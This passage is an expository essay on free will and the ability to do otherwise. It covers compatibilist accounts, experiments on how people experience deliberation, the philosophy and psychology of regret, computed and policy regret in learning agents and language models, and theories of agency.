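List mentions in a footnote that adding a second condition, that the agent would succeed if she tried, could handle cases like this. This gives the right answer about the gate, but it brings back the kind of conditional he wanted to avoid. His account is also closer to older forms of compatibilism than it first seems. The walker goes left only in a history in which she was in s1 instead of s2, and that history has a different physical past. *No Easy Compatibilism* concludes that List, like other compatibilists, has to reject the fixity of the past or of the laws, and that he hasn't explained why we may do so.

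Knowles agrees with List that we shouldn't hold everything fixed, but thinks List holds the wrong things fixed. Suppose we want to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van. We start with his options, the flavours the van sells, and then use his tastes to work out which one he will choose. His tastes don't determine his options. So to find out what an agent can do, Knowles says, we should hold fixed everything outside her will, down to the smallest particle, and leave her desires, values and intentions unspecified. An action is open to her if it is possible given what we have held fixed.

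This account handles the cases that caused trouble for the others. The walker can't go through the gate if the latch is going to jam. She can take a clear path even if physics and psychology are both deterministic and she always follows her ratings. The hypnotised woman can't go for a walk, because the hypnotist's influence comes from outside her will.

Incompatibilists often reply that what someone can "really" do is what she can do given everything about her situation. Knowles answers that if holding more facts fixed made a possibility more real, we should hold the future fixed too. Then nobody could do anything except what she does, whether or not determinism is true. He accepts, though, that an agent's whole situation is a reasonable place to start, so compatibilists have to give a reason for leaving her desires out.

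Knowles can conclude that the hypnotised woman isn't free to walk only by holding fixed something outside her that caused her desires. But in a deterministic world, the remote past is also outside everyone's will and caused everyone's desires. If we hold that fixed along with the laws, the walker can only go right. Knowles therefore needs a difference between a hypnotist who implants a desire and an ordinary history that produces one. There may well be one, since the walker's history left her able to compare the paths and act on what she found, while the hypnotist bypassed the woman's judgement. If so, the walker at the flood can truly say that she could have gone left, because the path was clear and only her own preference kept her off it.

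## Do people experience their options as undetermined?

The walker at the flood may mean that she could have taken the other path with everything in the world, including her own thoughts and desires, exactly as it was. This is a stronger claim than that the path was clear and only her own preference kept her off it. It may have seemed true to her at the fork. In 1984, the philosopher John Searle wrote that anyone who pays attention to their ordinary actions will sense that they could be doing something else, "all other conditions remaining the same". John Stuart Mill had reported the opposite in 1865. When we imagine having acted otherwise, he wrote, "we always suppose a difference in the antecedents", such as a stronger desire or knowledge we lacked at the time.

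Both described their own experience and assumed that other people's was the same. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) suspected that philosophers' theories influence what they find when they look inward, so for *The Phenomenology of Free Will* they asked people who had not studied the subject.

### What people say they mean

They surveyed 96 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes that had not yet reached free will. The students imagined or remembered making a tough decision between two alternatives and then thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". They picked the statement that best described what they had in mind:

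| "I could have chosen to do otherwise..." | Share |
|---|---|
| "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same" | 35% |
| "only if something had been different", such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind | 62% |
| Neither of these | 3% |

Most of the students therefore agreed with Mill. A smaller survey tested Austin's claim that a golfer who misses a short putt could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. It asked 33 people to imagine missing a short putt and thinking "I could have made that putt". Only 24% said they meant that they could have made it in exactly the same conditions. Another 43% said they meant that they could have made it only if something had been different, and 24% said they meant only that they sometimes make such putts and sometimes miss them.

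People who answer such questions may be theorising about a choice rather than reporting what it was like. Nahmias and colleagues therefore asked 12 people to think aloud while choosing between three apartments. The participants mostly mentioned features they liked or disliked, such as hardwood floors or the distance from campus, and then picked one. Nobody mentioned anything like a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice.

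The psychologist Honoria Wells had found something similar in 1927. She and five other trained observers chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials and reported everything they noticed. They usually said that one drink attracted them and the choice followed. Later they reported an experience of "self-activity", but only after instructions to attend closely to something they felt they had been missing. They described it in terms from theories they had studied, so they may have learned either to notice a real experience or to describe their choices as the theories did.

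This evidence is weak, as Nahmias and colleagues admit. The feeling of being able to do otherwise may be too faint or too familiar for people to mention, especially when one apartment is obviously better. Some philosophers who think free will requires indeterminism expect the feeling to be strongest when a person is torn between options. Yet when Malcolm Westcott asked people how free they felt in seven kinds of situation, they gave the lowest rating to choosing between two important options that seemed equal. However, someone who is torn may feel very strongly that she could go either way but find it unpleasant.

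### A sled at a fork

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, objected that the students had been reporting on past decisions, which may not have felt open when they made them. They also thought tough decisions were bad examples. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings, but he may have been expressing his commitment while still feeling the decision was up to him. And it was unclear whether the students understood what it would mean for everything to be "exactly the same".

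They ran three studies online, all with the same steps:

1. Participants considered a choice and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it felt like they could take either option.
2. Those who answered 5 or more read an explanation of determinism, which the researchers called "causal completeness". One example was that if we replayed the past up to the moment when Barack Obama chose Joe Biden as his running mate, Obama would choose Biden again.
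3. They answered true-or-false questions about the explanation. Anyone who got one wrong received a correction and a second try at a similar question, and those who failed again left the study.
4. The rest rated, again from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that their experience conflicted with causal completeness.

In one study, people imagined sledding towards a fork in a snowy path. In another they chose between charities, sometimes with 50 cents of real money. In the last they chose between two buttons, one of which would earn them a five-cent bonus. Answers above 4 mean that the experience, or what the person said about it, conflicts with determinism:

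| Situation | People | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined sled ride, before choosing a path | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined sled ride many years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined choice between two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Real choice between two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real choice between a tree charity and a childhood cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Real choice between two buttons | 41 | 5.34 |
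| Not knowing which button would earn the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

So people tended to think that their experience of choosing could not be accurate if determinism were true. It made no significant difference whether the choice was real or whether it was morally important. Deery and colleagues had expected people to see less conflict when they looked back on a choice, but those who imagined saying "I could have gone right instead of left" about an old sled ride saw just as much conflict. Looking back on a choice therefore doesn't seem to explain why the students gave such different answers.

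The bottom row shows the comparison condition, in which participants agreed that they didn't know for sure which button would earn the bonus. Most then disagreed that, if causal completeness was true, they *had* known. Deery and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish uncertainty from the ability to do otherwise, and that they see only the ability as conflicting with determinism. They take this as evidence against the view that "I can go left or right" just means that, for all I know, I might go either way.

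### Did the experiment test the right thing?

Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, object that this comparison is about the wrong kind of uncertainty. On the accounts that Kapitan and Pereboom give, a deliberator doesn't know which option she will take. But the participants reported not knowing which button was lucky. The walker could know everything about both paths and still not know which she would choose. A better comparison would ask people whether, if determinism is true, they were wrong to feel undecided.

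Participants could also pass the true-or-false test without understanding determinism. In 2023, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave further statements to people who had passed a simple test of this kind. About 95% of one group agreed with at least one of four statements that confused determinism with fatalism. In another group, about 95% agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effect in a deterministic world. About two thirds of a third group accepted a statement that introduced some indeterminism. Agreeing with one statement out of four is weak evidence of confusion, but so many people did so that passing a short test is little evidence of understanding.

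These mistakes can bias answers in different directions. Someone who thinks her desires would have no effect will find determinism more threatening than it is, while someone who thinks it leaves a little room for chance will find it less threatening. Deery and colleagues have some evidence that confusion did not produce their result. In the imagined choice between tree charities, people who understood determinism at once gave a mean answer of 5.96, compared with 4.82 for those who had needed correction. The difference was similar for the choice between buttons but narrowly missed statistical significance, and there was no such difference elsewhere.

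The wording of the questions may matter more. The explanation of determinism included the claim that Obama's choice of Biden "had to happen". People choosing charities or buttons then rated whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently". If Kratzer is right that the meaning of "could" depends on what the speaker holds fixed, they might have agreed because they now held the whole past fixed, which they hadn't done when they said they could choose either. The sledding questions avoid this problem because they ask whether there was "something mistaken" about how the decision felt or what the person said. Their means were the two lowest for choices, but both were still clearly above 4. So the wording may have raised some scores, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

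### What children say

In 2004, Shaun Nichols reported that six-year-olds say a person could have done something else but an inanimate object could not. He suggested that children think people make choices that nothing else determines. A simpler explanation is that children notice that objects, unlike people, have no alternatives to compare. A child can notice this without having any opinion on whether people's choices have causes.

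Tamar Kushnir, Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2015) asked American four- and six-year-olds whether people can choose to go against their own desires, either by holding back from something they want to do or by doing something they don't want to do. The older children were more likely to say that people can. Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, put similar questions to 67 Chinese children of the same ages and also found that the older ones were more likely to say that people have a choice. However, the American children were more likely than the Chinese children to say that people can hold back.

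In another experiment, young children who were better at leaving a forbidden toy alone tended to think people had *less* choice, at least if they faced the toy before answering the questions. This seems to count against the idea that children come to believe that people have choices by noticing their own growing self-control.

A child can think that people are able to resist their desires without thinking that people's choices are undetermined. Mill would say that someone who wants a biscuit may leave it on the plate because she cares more about pleasing her mother. The differences with age and between countries suggest that these judgements depend partly on what children learn about people, and not only on a feeling that everyone has when choosing. But children everywhere may have the same feeling and talk about it differently.

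### Openness, or no known cause?

The adults' answers may show that their experience represents metaphysical openness, meaning that the walker's options seem open to her even given the entire past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, this is an illusion. Alternatively, her experience may represent two paths she can take without representing any cause that will settle which one she takes, and she may then describe it as an experience of there being no such cause.

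The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks people confuse an experience that doesn't present an action as determined with one that presents the action as not determined. A photograph of the front of a house doesn't show a back door, but that doesn't mean it shows that the house has no back door. Kapitan drew the same distinction for a deliberator's beliefs.

*The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias 2023), a chapter by one member of each team, says that the evidence "appears to cut both ways". It also describes Deery's theory of how the mistake could arise. When the walker plans, she treats her choice as something she can set to "left" or "right", and works out what would follow without considering what causes the choice itself. This is like McCarthy and Hayes's method of cutting a machine's output wire. If someone then asks her about determinism, she has to think of the same choice as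 an effect of earlier events, with only one possible result. These two ways of thinking are consistent, because one leaves out causes that the other includes, but they seem to conflict, so she concludes that her experience conflicts with determinism.

If people experience metaphysical openness, we would expect most of them to say that they could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same, but only 35% of the students did. If they experience only their options and no known cause, their answers should depend on whether they have just been thinking about what causes choices. People asked what they mean should mention different desires and considerations, while people who have just read an explanation of determinism should report a conflict. The two teams found these patterns, which favours the second, more modest account.

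The support is not strong, however. The two teams used different participants, choices and questions, and any of these could explain the difference in their results. Deery also developed his theory after the 2013 experiments, so the fit between them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Nahmias and colleagues also point out that someone who believes in undetermined choices could explain the 62%. Perhaps the students assumed that what had to be different was something they controlled, such as how much weight to give a reason.

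A more direct test would ask people about a choice while they are making it, before anyone mentions determinism. They could say whether it feels as if nothing has already settled what they will do, as if something has, or neither. People who experience metaphysical openness should pick the first answer, and people who merely notice no cause should say "neither". But in their review of this research, Honma and colleagues discuss only the two teams' experiments as direct tests of whether adults' experience of deliberating fits with determinism, and they describe no replication of either.

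They also suggest there may be no single experience to describe, because the experience may vary between people and from one choice to the next. Most people do seem to share the feeling of being able to take either option. Deery and colleagues asked about this feeling in five conditions, and 195 of the 214 people they counted, or 91%, reported it. Both accounts of the experience predict this.

Kapitan thought it might take experimental psychology to settle whether deliberators must regard their options as undetermined. These experiments can't settle it in van Inwagen's favour, because his claim is about everyone who deliberates and an average allows for exceptions. Deery and colleagues distinguish what people now believe about their deliberations from what they could come to believe, and from what some other rational being might believe. They think their results show that most people's present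 beliefs conflict with determinism. Caruso, who offered himself as an example of a determinist who deliberates, may have changed his beliefs about his own deliberations.

Even if choosing involves an experience of metaphysical openness, that experience might not be completely mistaken in a deterministic world. Deery compares it with seeing colours. A ripe apple looks as if a simple red quality covers its surface, and there is good reason to think that nothing has such a quality. We still distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one, because a real apple has whatever property normally causes experiences of red. Similarly, an experience of choosing freely could be accurate enough if the person has whatever capacities normally produce it, and people in a deterministic world could have those capacities.

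Deery and colleagues think the experience represents choices as undetermined, but they don't regard it as evidence that choices are undetermined. Their caution seems right, because if a planning procedure leaves the causes of its own choice out of its model, the model will contain no such causes, whether or not they exist.

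## What does regret compare, and must the alternative have been possible?

When the walker reaches the flood, she knows how her choice turned out. She has 0, and she would have had 3 on the left path. She may regret the outcome because the left path would have been better, or the decision because she thinks she chose badly.

The flood alone gives her no reason to regret the decision. Suppose the right-hand path is worth 5 if dry and 0 if flooded, while the left is worth 3. If the chance of a flood is 10%, going right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average. Going right is the better bet as long as that chance is below 40%, where the two paths are worth the same (0.6 × 5 = 3). If nothing she knew suggested such a high risk, she chose well and was unlucky.

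She would have reason to regret the decision if she hadn't bothered to read a posted notice about the flood. She would then imagine herself choosing more carefully. When she regrets only the outcome, she imagines herself going left on the information she had, which would have been a worse decision with a better result.

Mixing up the two can lead to worse decisions. If the walker avoids the right-hand path from now on because of one flood, and the chance of a flood is still 10%, she gives up an average of 1.5 per walk. *Once bitten, twice shy* (2015) describes a similar mistake in a card game where the best strategy was to stop after turning over five cards. Players who had not just regretted something stopped after about six. Those who had just regretted a decision in a different task turned over more, and 56% of them lost.

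### James's dilemma

William James, in *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), argued that regret makes no sense unless something else was really possible. James, an American philosopher and psychologist, was thinking of what he called "judgments of regret", especially about cruelty and treachery. His example was a man in Brockton who had confessed to murdering his wife because she bored him. The argument goes like this:

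1. To call the murder bad is to say that something else ought to have happened instead.
2. If determinism is true, nothing else could have happened instead.
3. So if determinism is true, the universe is a place where what ought to be is impossible.

James considers this a form of pessimism. He adds that it is absurd for a determinist to regret only the murder, since the murder could not have been different while everything else stayed the same. She would have to regret the whole universe that made it inevitable.

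A determinist could avoid pessimism by giving up regret and trusting that the murder was somehow for the best. But then everyone who regrets the murder is making a mistake, and if determinism is true, that mistake is still something that ought not to be but had to be.

James considers one more way to resolve the problem, which is that the purpose of the universe may be to teach us what good and evil are. The murder and the mistaken regret would then both serve that purpose. He thinks this view is consistent but would encourage people to do wrong for the sake of the experience. He had already heard a preacher say he was willing to sin like David if he could also repent like David. James concludes that he cannot understand regret "without the admission of real, genuine possibilities in the world".

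William James uses "real possibility" to mean metaphysical openness. He imagines that he walks home from his lecture along Divinity Avenue, and that the universe then goes back ten minutes and he takes Oxford Street, with everything else the same. He says nobody watching could tell which walk was impossible if determinism is true. He is right, but observers don't know what is going on in his brain, so their inability to tell doesn't show that both walks were possible.

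James admits that he can't prove his view and says he only finds the alternatives harder to accept. Bromhall (2018) reports that the philosopher Richard Gale complained that James exploited common-sense intuitions about regret.

### The determinist's reply

A determinist can reject step 1. An earthquake can be bad, and people can wish it had not happened, without anyone thinking it was avoidable. Calling it bad means comparing it with something better. The murder could likewise be bad, and people could wish it had not happened, without thinking it was avoidable.

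She can also point out that regret is useful, even in a deterministic world. Someone who regrets an action is less likely to repeat it, so the regret is one of the causes of what they do next.

James would answer that regret can be useful and still be mistaken. He describes people who defend regret for its effects while admitting that it involves "the error of supposing that the past could have been different". The determinist therefore needs to show that regret doesn't have to involve this error.

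To learn from the flood, the walker needs to know that going left would have been better, and that she would have gone left if she had decided to. Regretting that she didn't fly over the water would teach her nothing. So regret that guides later choices does need an alternative within the agent's power, but only in the sense that compatibilists say is consistent with determinism, which doesn't require the alternative to have been metaphysically open.

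James has a stronger case about self-blame. He asks how it can make sense to condemn ourselves for taking the wrong way unless the right way was open to us. Someone who blames herself seems to mean more than that she should do better next time, since she may blame herself on her deathbed for something she will never have the chance to do again. A determinist can keep regret either way. She could give up this kind of blame, or she could argue that the compatibilist's "could" is enough for blame as well.

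### Regret without fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a kind of regret that involves no self-blame. In "Moral Luck" (1976), he imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will be sorry that the child died, but the driver will feel something different because he is the one who did it. Williams called this agent-regret.

Other people will try to comfort the driver by telling him, rightly, that he was not to blame. But Williams observed that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily. The driver may also want to make amends, even though he did nothing wrong.

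Agent-regret is about what the agent did, but it doesn't imply that he made a bad decision. It also seems to be more than a comparison of outcomes. Suppose the driver learns that another lorry was close behind his and would have killed the child if his hadn't. Then he didn't make the outcome worse, but he still killed the child, and few people would expect him to stop feeling terrible about it.

Psychologists usually define regret more narrowly, as something people feel only if they chose freely and chose badly, according to *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021). The paper proposes instead that circumstances can cause regret by forcing people to act against their own intentions. If so, someone can regret an action even though she had no acceptable alternative.

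### Losses that do not hurt

Brain damage can leave someone able to notice that another choice would have been better but unable to feel pained by it. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes.

In each round, participants chose between two wheels of fortune, on which they could win or lose 50 or 200 francs. In some rounds they saw only where their chosen wheel stopped, and in others they saw where both stopped. They then rated how they felt, from −50 (extremely sad) to 50 (extremely happy).

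The healthy participants' feelings depended heavily on the other wheel's result. When they lost 50, they felt bad if the other wheel won 200 but hardly minded if it lost 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel won 200. They were less upset when their own wheel had stopped in the wrong place. Camille and colleagues call that feeling disappointment and use "regret" for the feeling of having chosen the wrong wheel.

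The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result made no difference to their feelings. The experimenter checked that they had taken in the results of both wheels, so a patient who lost 50 while the other wheel won 200 knew enough to work out that he had missed out on 250, but he felt no worse for it. Three patients with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes felt regret as usual.

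The patients with orbitofrontal damage also lost 110 on average, while the healthy participants won about 367, most of it (about 297) in the rounds where they saw both wheels. The healthy participants' choices suggested they were trying to avoid regret as well as to win, but the patients' choices showed no clear sign of this.

Five patients are too few to show how much of the difference in winnings came from the lack of regret and how much from other effects of the damage. But in *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), participants without brain damage also reported less regret over their gambles when researchers applied a weak electric current to the same region than when they only pretended to.

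### Rats that pass up a good offer

In 2014, the neuroscientists Adam Steiner and David Redish reported that rats show something like regret. They let four rats run around a ring with four feeders, each with its own flavour of food. When a rat arrived at a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait to be fed, and it could wait or move on. Each session lasted an hour, so waiting at one feeder left less time for the others.

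Each rat had a fairly stable limit on how long it would wait for each flavour. Sometimes a rat skipped an offer below its limit and then met one above it. For example, one rat that would usually wait up to 18 seconds for cherry skipped an 8-second wait. It then faced a 25-second wait for banana, for which its limit was also 18 seconds.

Steiner and Redish compared these situations with two others in which a rat met a bad offer without having made a mistake:

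| Previous offer | What the rat did | Next offer | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Skipped it | Bad | Regret |
| Good | Waited for the food | Bad | Disappointment |
| Bad | Skipped it | Bad | Disappointment |

After skipping a good offer, the rats tended to stop and look back towards the feeder they had passed. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, another region involved in reward, resembled the activity on arriving at that feeder much more than the activity on getting food there, so it seemed to relate more to the missed choice than to the food. The rats were also more willing to wait for the bad offer. When they did, they spent about 15 seconds on the food before leaving, instead of the usual 25.

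*Mice learn to avoid regret* (2018) describes a follow-up with 31 mice. At first the mice often accepted a long wait and then gave up on it. Over several weeks, they learned to consider an offer before accepting it, so they had fewer such mistakes to correct.

The Hedgehog Review (2014) objected that the rat study relies on a thin definition of regret. Steiner and Redish define regret as recognising that another option would have turned out better, then show that rats meet this definition. The objection is fair if the question is whether the rats felt anything painful, because an animal could recognise a missed option without minding.

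The rats' behaviour doesn't settle this either. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (2021) reports that, in a version of the task for people, participants were *less* likely to accept a bad offer after skipping a good one, and also less likely to pause. So waiting for a bad offer isn't a reliable sign of regret. The brain recordings are better evidence, but they support only the claim that rats represent an option they have passed up. They can't show whether this is unpleasant for the rat.

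### Do children who feel regret choose better?

If regret guides later choices, people who feel it should do better when they face the same choice again. O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014), in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, tested this with six- and seven-year-olds, because some children that age feel regret and others don't yet.

Each child chose one of two boxes and won one token. The experimenter then revealed that the other box had contained ten tokens, and the child said whether she now felt happier, sadder or the same. The next day, she faced the same boxes with the same prizes and could pay one token to switch. She also made a choice between two boxes that each contained one token, where switching was a waste. O'Connor and colleagues counted a child as choosing well if she paid to switch only where it would win her ten tokens:

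| | Chose well after feeling regret | Chose well after feeling no regret |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 26 of 38 (68%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Second group | 38 of 61 (62%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |

The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the children's ages and, in the second group, for their vocabulary.

In a further experiment with 60 children, the researchers asked each child on the second day what was in each box before letting her choose. Nearly all of them remembered, and nearly all switched to the box with ten tokens, including 21 of the 24 who had felt no regret. This suggests that regret helps by bringing the comparison to mind at the right time, and that a simple question can have much the same effect. The question didn't remove every difference between the groups, since 15 of the 24 children who had felt no regret also wasted a token switching between the boxes with equal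 prizes, compared with 10 of the 36 who had felt it.

A child may not have to feel responsible for the bad result. In *Regret and adaptive decision making in young children*, O'Connor, McCormack and colleagues (2015) repeated the game with 229 children, but a die roll picked the box for some of them. Children who chose for themselves were more likely to feel sadder about the ten tokens than children who watched the experimenter roll the die. But many children in the second group felt sadder too, and in every group the sadder children were more likely to choose well the next day. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that the children who had not chosen may have felt frustration rather than regret, and that either feeling is enough to help children choose better.

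The children were probably not switching to avoid regret they expected to feel. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the best prize was in a box they hadn't chosen, only 75 of 211 thought they would feel sadder, while 101 thought they would feel happier.

Children's feelings depend on whether they could have had the other prize. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking elicits emotional change in young children*, had 160 children open one of two boxes. Some could open either box, while others could open only one. Jones, Gautam and Redshaw (2025), in *The Role of Controllability and Foreseeability in Children's Counterfactual Emotions*, report that children with a choice were more likely to react to seeing the other prize. The difference came from an ordinary obstacle, like the locked gate on the left path, and had nothing to do with determinism.

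But young children don't always focus on what they controlled. Jones and colleagues invented a game in which the child picked one box and a spinning wheel picked another. If the boxes contained balls of different colours, the child lost all her stickers. She would have kept them if either she or the wheel had picked differently. Younger children tended to feel worse about the wheel's box, and not many felt worse about their own until they were eight or nine.

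*"I should have known!" How foreseeability influences children's experiences of regret* also reports similar results from a second game. The children chose two boxes with disappointing prizes. One had a window underneath, so a child could have seen the prize if she had thought to look. Again, it was mostly the older children who felt worse about the mistake they could have foreseen. Children may therefore be able to regret an outcome before they can tell which part of it to learn from.

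### Regret as a number

Computer scientists who study learning programs use "regret" for a quantity that involves no feeling at all. Suppose an agent chooses an action in each of several rounds. Its computed regret is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned if the agent had taken it every time, minus the total the agent actually earned:

regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

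Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, bₜ is what the other player or the environment did in that round, and u is the resulting payoff. If a program's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, in the long run it does at least about as well as if it had known from the start which single action was best.

Suppose the walker goes right on five days and finds the path flooded on one of them. She gets 4 × 5 + 0 = 20, while going left every day would have given her 5 × 3 = 15. Her computed regret is zero, even if she was upset about the flood. She would have had 23 if she had gone left on the day of the flood and right on the others, but the formula compares her total only with the totals from taking the same path every day.

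The formula also assumes that bₜ would have been the same whatever the agent did. This is reasonable for floods, since the river doesn't react to the walker's choices, but much less reasonable when the other party is watching the agent and may respond to what it does.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one of them defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against someone who cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move:

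| | Agent always defects | Agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Other player's moves | cooperates once, then defects nine times | cooperates ten times |
| Agent's total | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Total from the other action, with those moves held fixed | 3 + 9 × 0 = 3 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Computed regret | 0 | 20 |

By this measure, the agent that earned 14 has nothing to regret, and the agent that earned 30 should have done something else. Both conclusions are wrong. The agent that earned 30 could never have earned 50, because the other player would have stopped cooperating after the first round. The agent that earned 14 would have earned 30 by cooperating, not 3.

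Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure, policy regret, for opponents who react. It compares the agent's total with what the best single action would have earned if the agent had taken it every time and the other player had responded accordingly. The agent that always defects has a policy regret of 30 − 14 = 16, and the one that always cooperates has a policy regret of 0.

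According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), the usual measure of regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) points out that the two measures are the same if the other party ignores what the agent does. So the walker can use either one.

Policy regret is harder to keep low, because the agent's record doesn't contain the information it needs. An agent that has always defected has never seen how the other player treats someone who cooperates. Arora and colleagues proved that an agent that learns only the payoff of the action it took cannot guarantee that its average policy regret will shrink towards zero if the opponent can remember everything. For instance, the opponent might punish the agent forever for its first move.

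The agent can learn more if the opponent's memory is limited. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents that respond only to the agent's most recent ways of playing. If the agent sticks to one way of playing for long enough, the opponent forgets everything earlier, and the agent can see how the opponent responds to that way alone.

### What "could have done better" leaves out

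The question "Could the agent that always defected have done better?" is incomplete until we say what we are holding fixed, as Kratzer's account of "could" would lead us to expect. If we hold fixed the other player's ten moves, the answer is no, because 14 is the most anyone could have earned against them. But if we hold fixed the other player's *rule* for choosing moves, the answer is yes, because cooperating would have earned 30.

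We also need to say which alternatives we are considering. If the agent may change its action during the game, it can do better still by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. That earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, so the agent that always defected missed out on 18 rather than 16.

Some answers are still better than others. To find out what would have happened if the agent had always cooperated, we should let the other player's moves change, because that player copies the agent. Holding those moves fixed would describe a different opponent. The agent should also use the 16 rather than the 0 if it wants to learn how to play against copiers.

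Newcomb's problem makes it harder to decide what to hold fixed, because the predictor has already acted when the agent chooses. An agent that takes both boxes has no regret if we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, but $999,000 of regret if we let the prediction change with its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agent's moves cause the other player's later moves, so even someone who would take both boxes can agree that policy regret is the right measure.

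### Regret in language models

Researchers have used computed regret to test language models that make a series of decisions. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested models on repeated choices and repeated games, and found that their total regret often grew slowly enough for the average regret per decision to shrink. But it found simple cases in which the average did not shrink for GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time.

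The paper proposes training models directly to have low regret. The researchers generate many sequences of possible losses, calculate the model's regret on each, and adjust the model to reduce it. Unlike ordinary training, this doesn't require someone to label the right action in each situation. The researchers prove that, with enough sequences and enough weight on the worst ones, this method amounts to reducing the largest regret the model could have on any sequence. Each sequence is fixed in advance, so this is the measure of regret that leaves out how the other party might have responded to a different action.

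A model often has to find out what its options are worth by trying them. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of paying out. Most set-ups did badly, often because the model settled on one option too early and never returned to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results.

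In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that small models from Google's Gemma 2 family often worked out which option was best to try but then picked a different one. Further training lowered the models' regret by rewarding them for good results after they reasoned in their own words.

Today's models are far more capable than any of these, so the results are a poor guide to how much regret current agents would have. A regret score also doesn't show that a model has compared its options. Researchers calculate it from the model's choices and the payoffs, so an agent that had never considered cooperating would still have a policy regret of 16.

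## Does being an agent require having alternatives?

Someone might object that a program that has never considered cooperating is hardly an agent, because an agent must have alternatives. This could mean at least three things:

- More than one action must be metaphysically open to it.
- It must be able to do otherwise in some weaker sense that determinism allows.
- It must represent more than one action, as the robot at the fork does when it marks both paths as reachable.

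An agent can have alternatives in one sense but not in another. If determinism is true, the walker's options are not metaphysically open, but she still represents both paths and may be able to take either. If she turns right out of habit, without thinking of the left path, she may be able to go left even though she does not represent it as an option.

### Settling what nothing had settled

The philosopher Helen Steward argues that there could be no agents in a deterministic world, not even cats. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, bases this on what it is to act, and not on whether blame would be fair:

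1. When an agent acts, it settles something at that moment, such as how its body will move.
2. Nobody can settle a question that something has already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settled every question long ago.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

Many philosophers would reject step 1 as Steward means it. They think an action is a bodily movement that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way, which could happen in a deterministic world. Steward thinks this account leaves out the agent, who still has to act, and might not, however strong her desires or firm her decision. The account also fits badly with pacing or fidgeting, where it is hard to find a belief and a desire behind each movement.

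Steward accepts that agents sometimes can't refrain from what they do. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it, but if the cat is really acting, it can still vary its route and how often it pauses. A mother whose children are in a burning house may be unable to stop herself from running in, but she can use the front door or the back. Steward thinks such cases are rare, and that we usually have alternatives in what we do as well as in how we do it.

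Steward claims that agency is essentially indeterministic, which may seem to have the absurd consequence that physicists could discover that there are no agents. She replies that determinism isn't a question for physics alone, because it is a further question whether physics fixes everything else, such as stock market crashes. But she accepts that physicists might one day prove determinism, and says that she would then have to withdraw her claim. This weakens her position, because if we would go on calling cats and people agents after such a discovery, our idea of an agent doesn't seem to require indeterminism.

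### A power to act or refrain

Maria Alvarez also thinks that agents need alternatives, but she takes no side on determinism. Her paper *Agency and Two-way Powers* (2013) describes human agency as a "two-way power", an idea that goes back to Aristotle. Hearing is a one-way power, because someone with working ears will hear a loud enough sound whether she wants to or not. By contrast, when someone knows how to cook an omelette and has eggs and a pan, it is still up to her whether she cooks one.

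A two-way power can't just be two one-way powers put together. One-way powers always operate when the conditions are right, so someone who had one for cooking and another for not cooking would have to do both at once.

People also do things over which they had no two-way power. If someone presses a button without knowing that it will start a war, she starts the war, but the only two-way power she exercised was the power to press the button or not.

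Alvarez disagrees with Steward about the mother at the burning house. If someone told the mother that running in would make her children more likely to die, she would stay outside. Alvarez concludes that she was able to stay outside all along and only lacked a motive.

This is a good test of whether someone's behaviour is under her control. However, it concerns what the mother would do if she believed something different, and a determinist can agree that she would then stay outside. The test doesn't establish Alvarez's stronger claim that the mother could have chosen to stay outside with exactly the motives she had.

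### Settling things in a deterministic world

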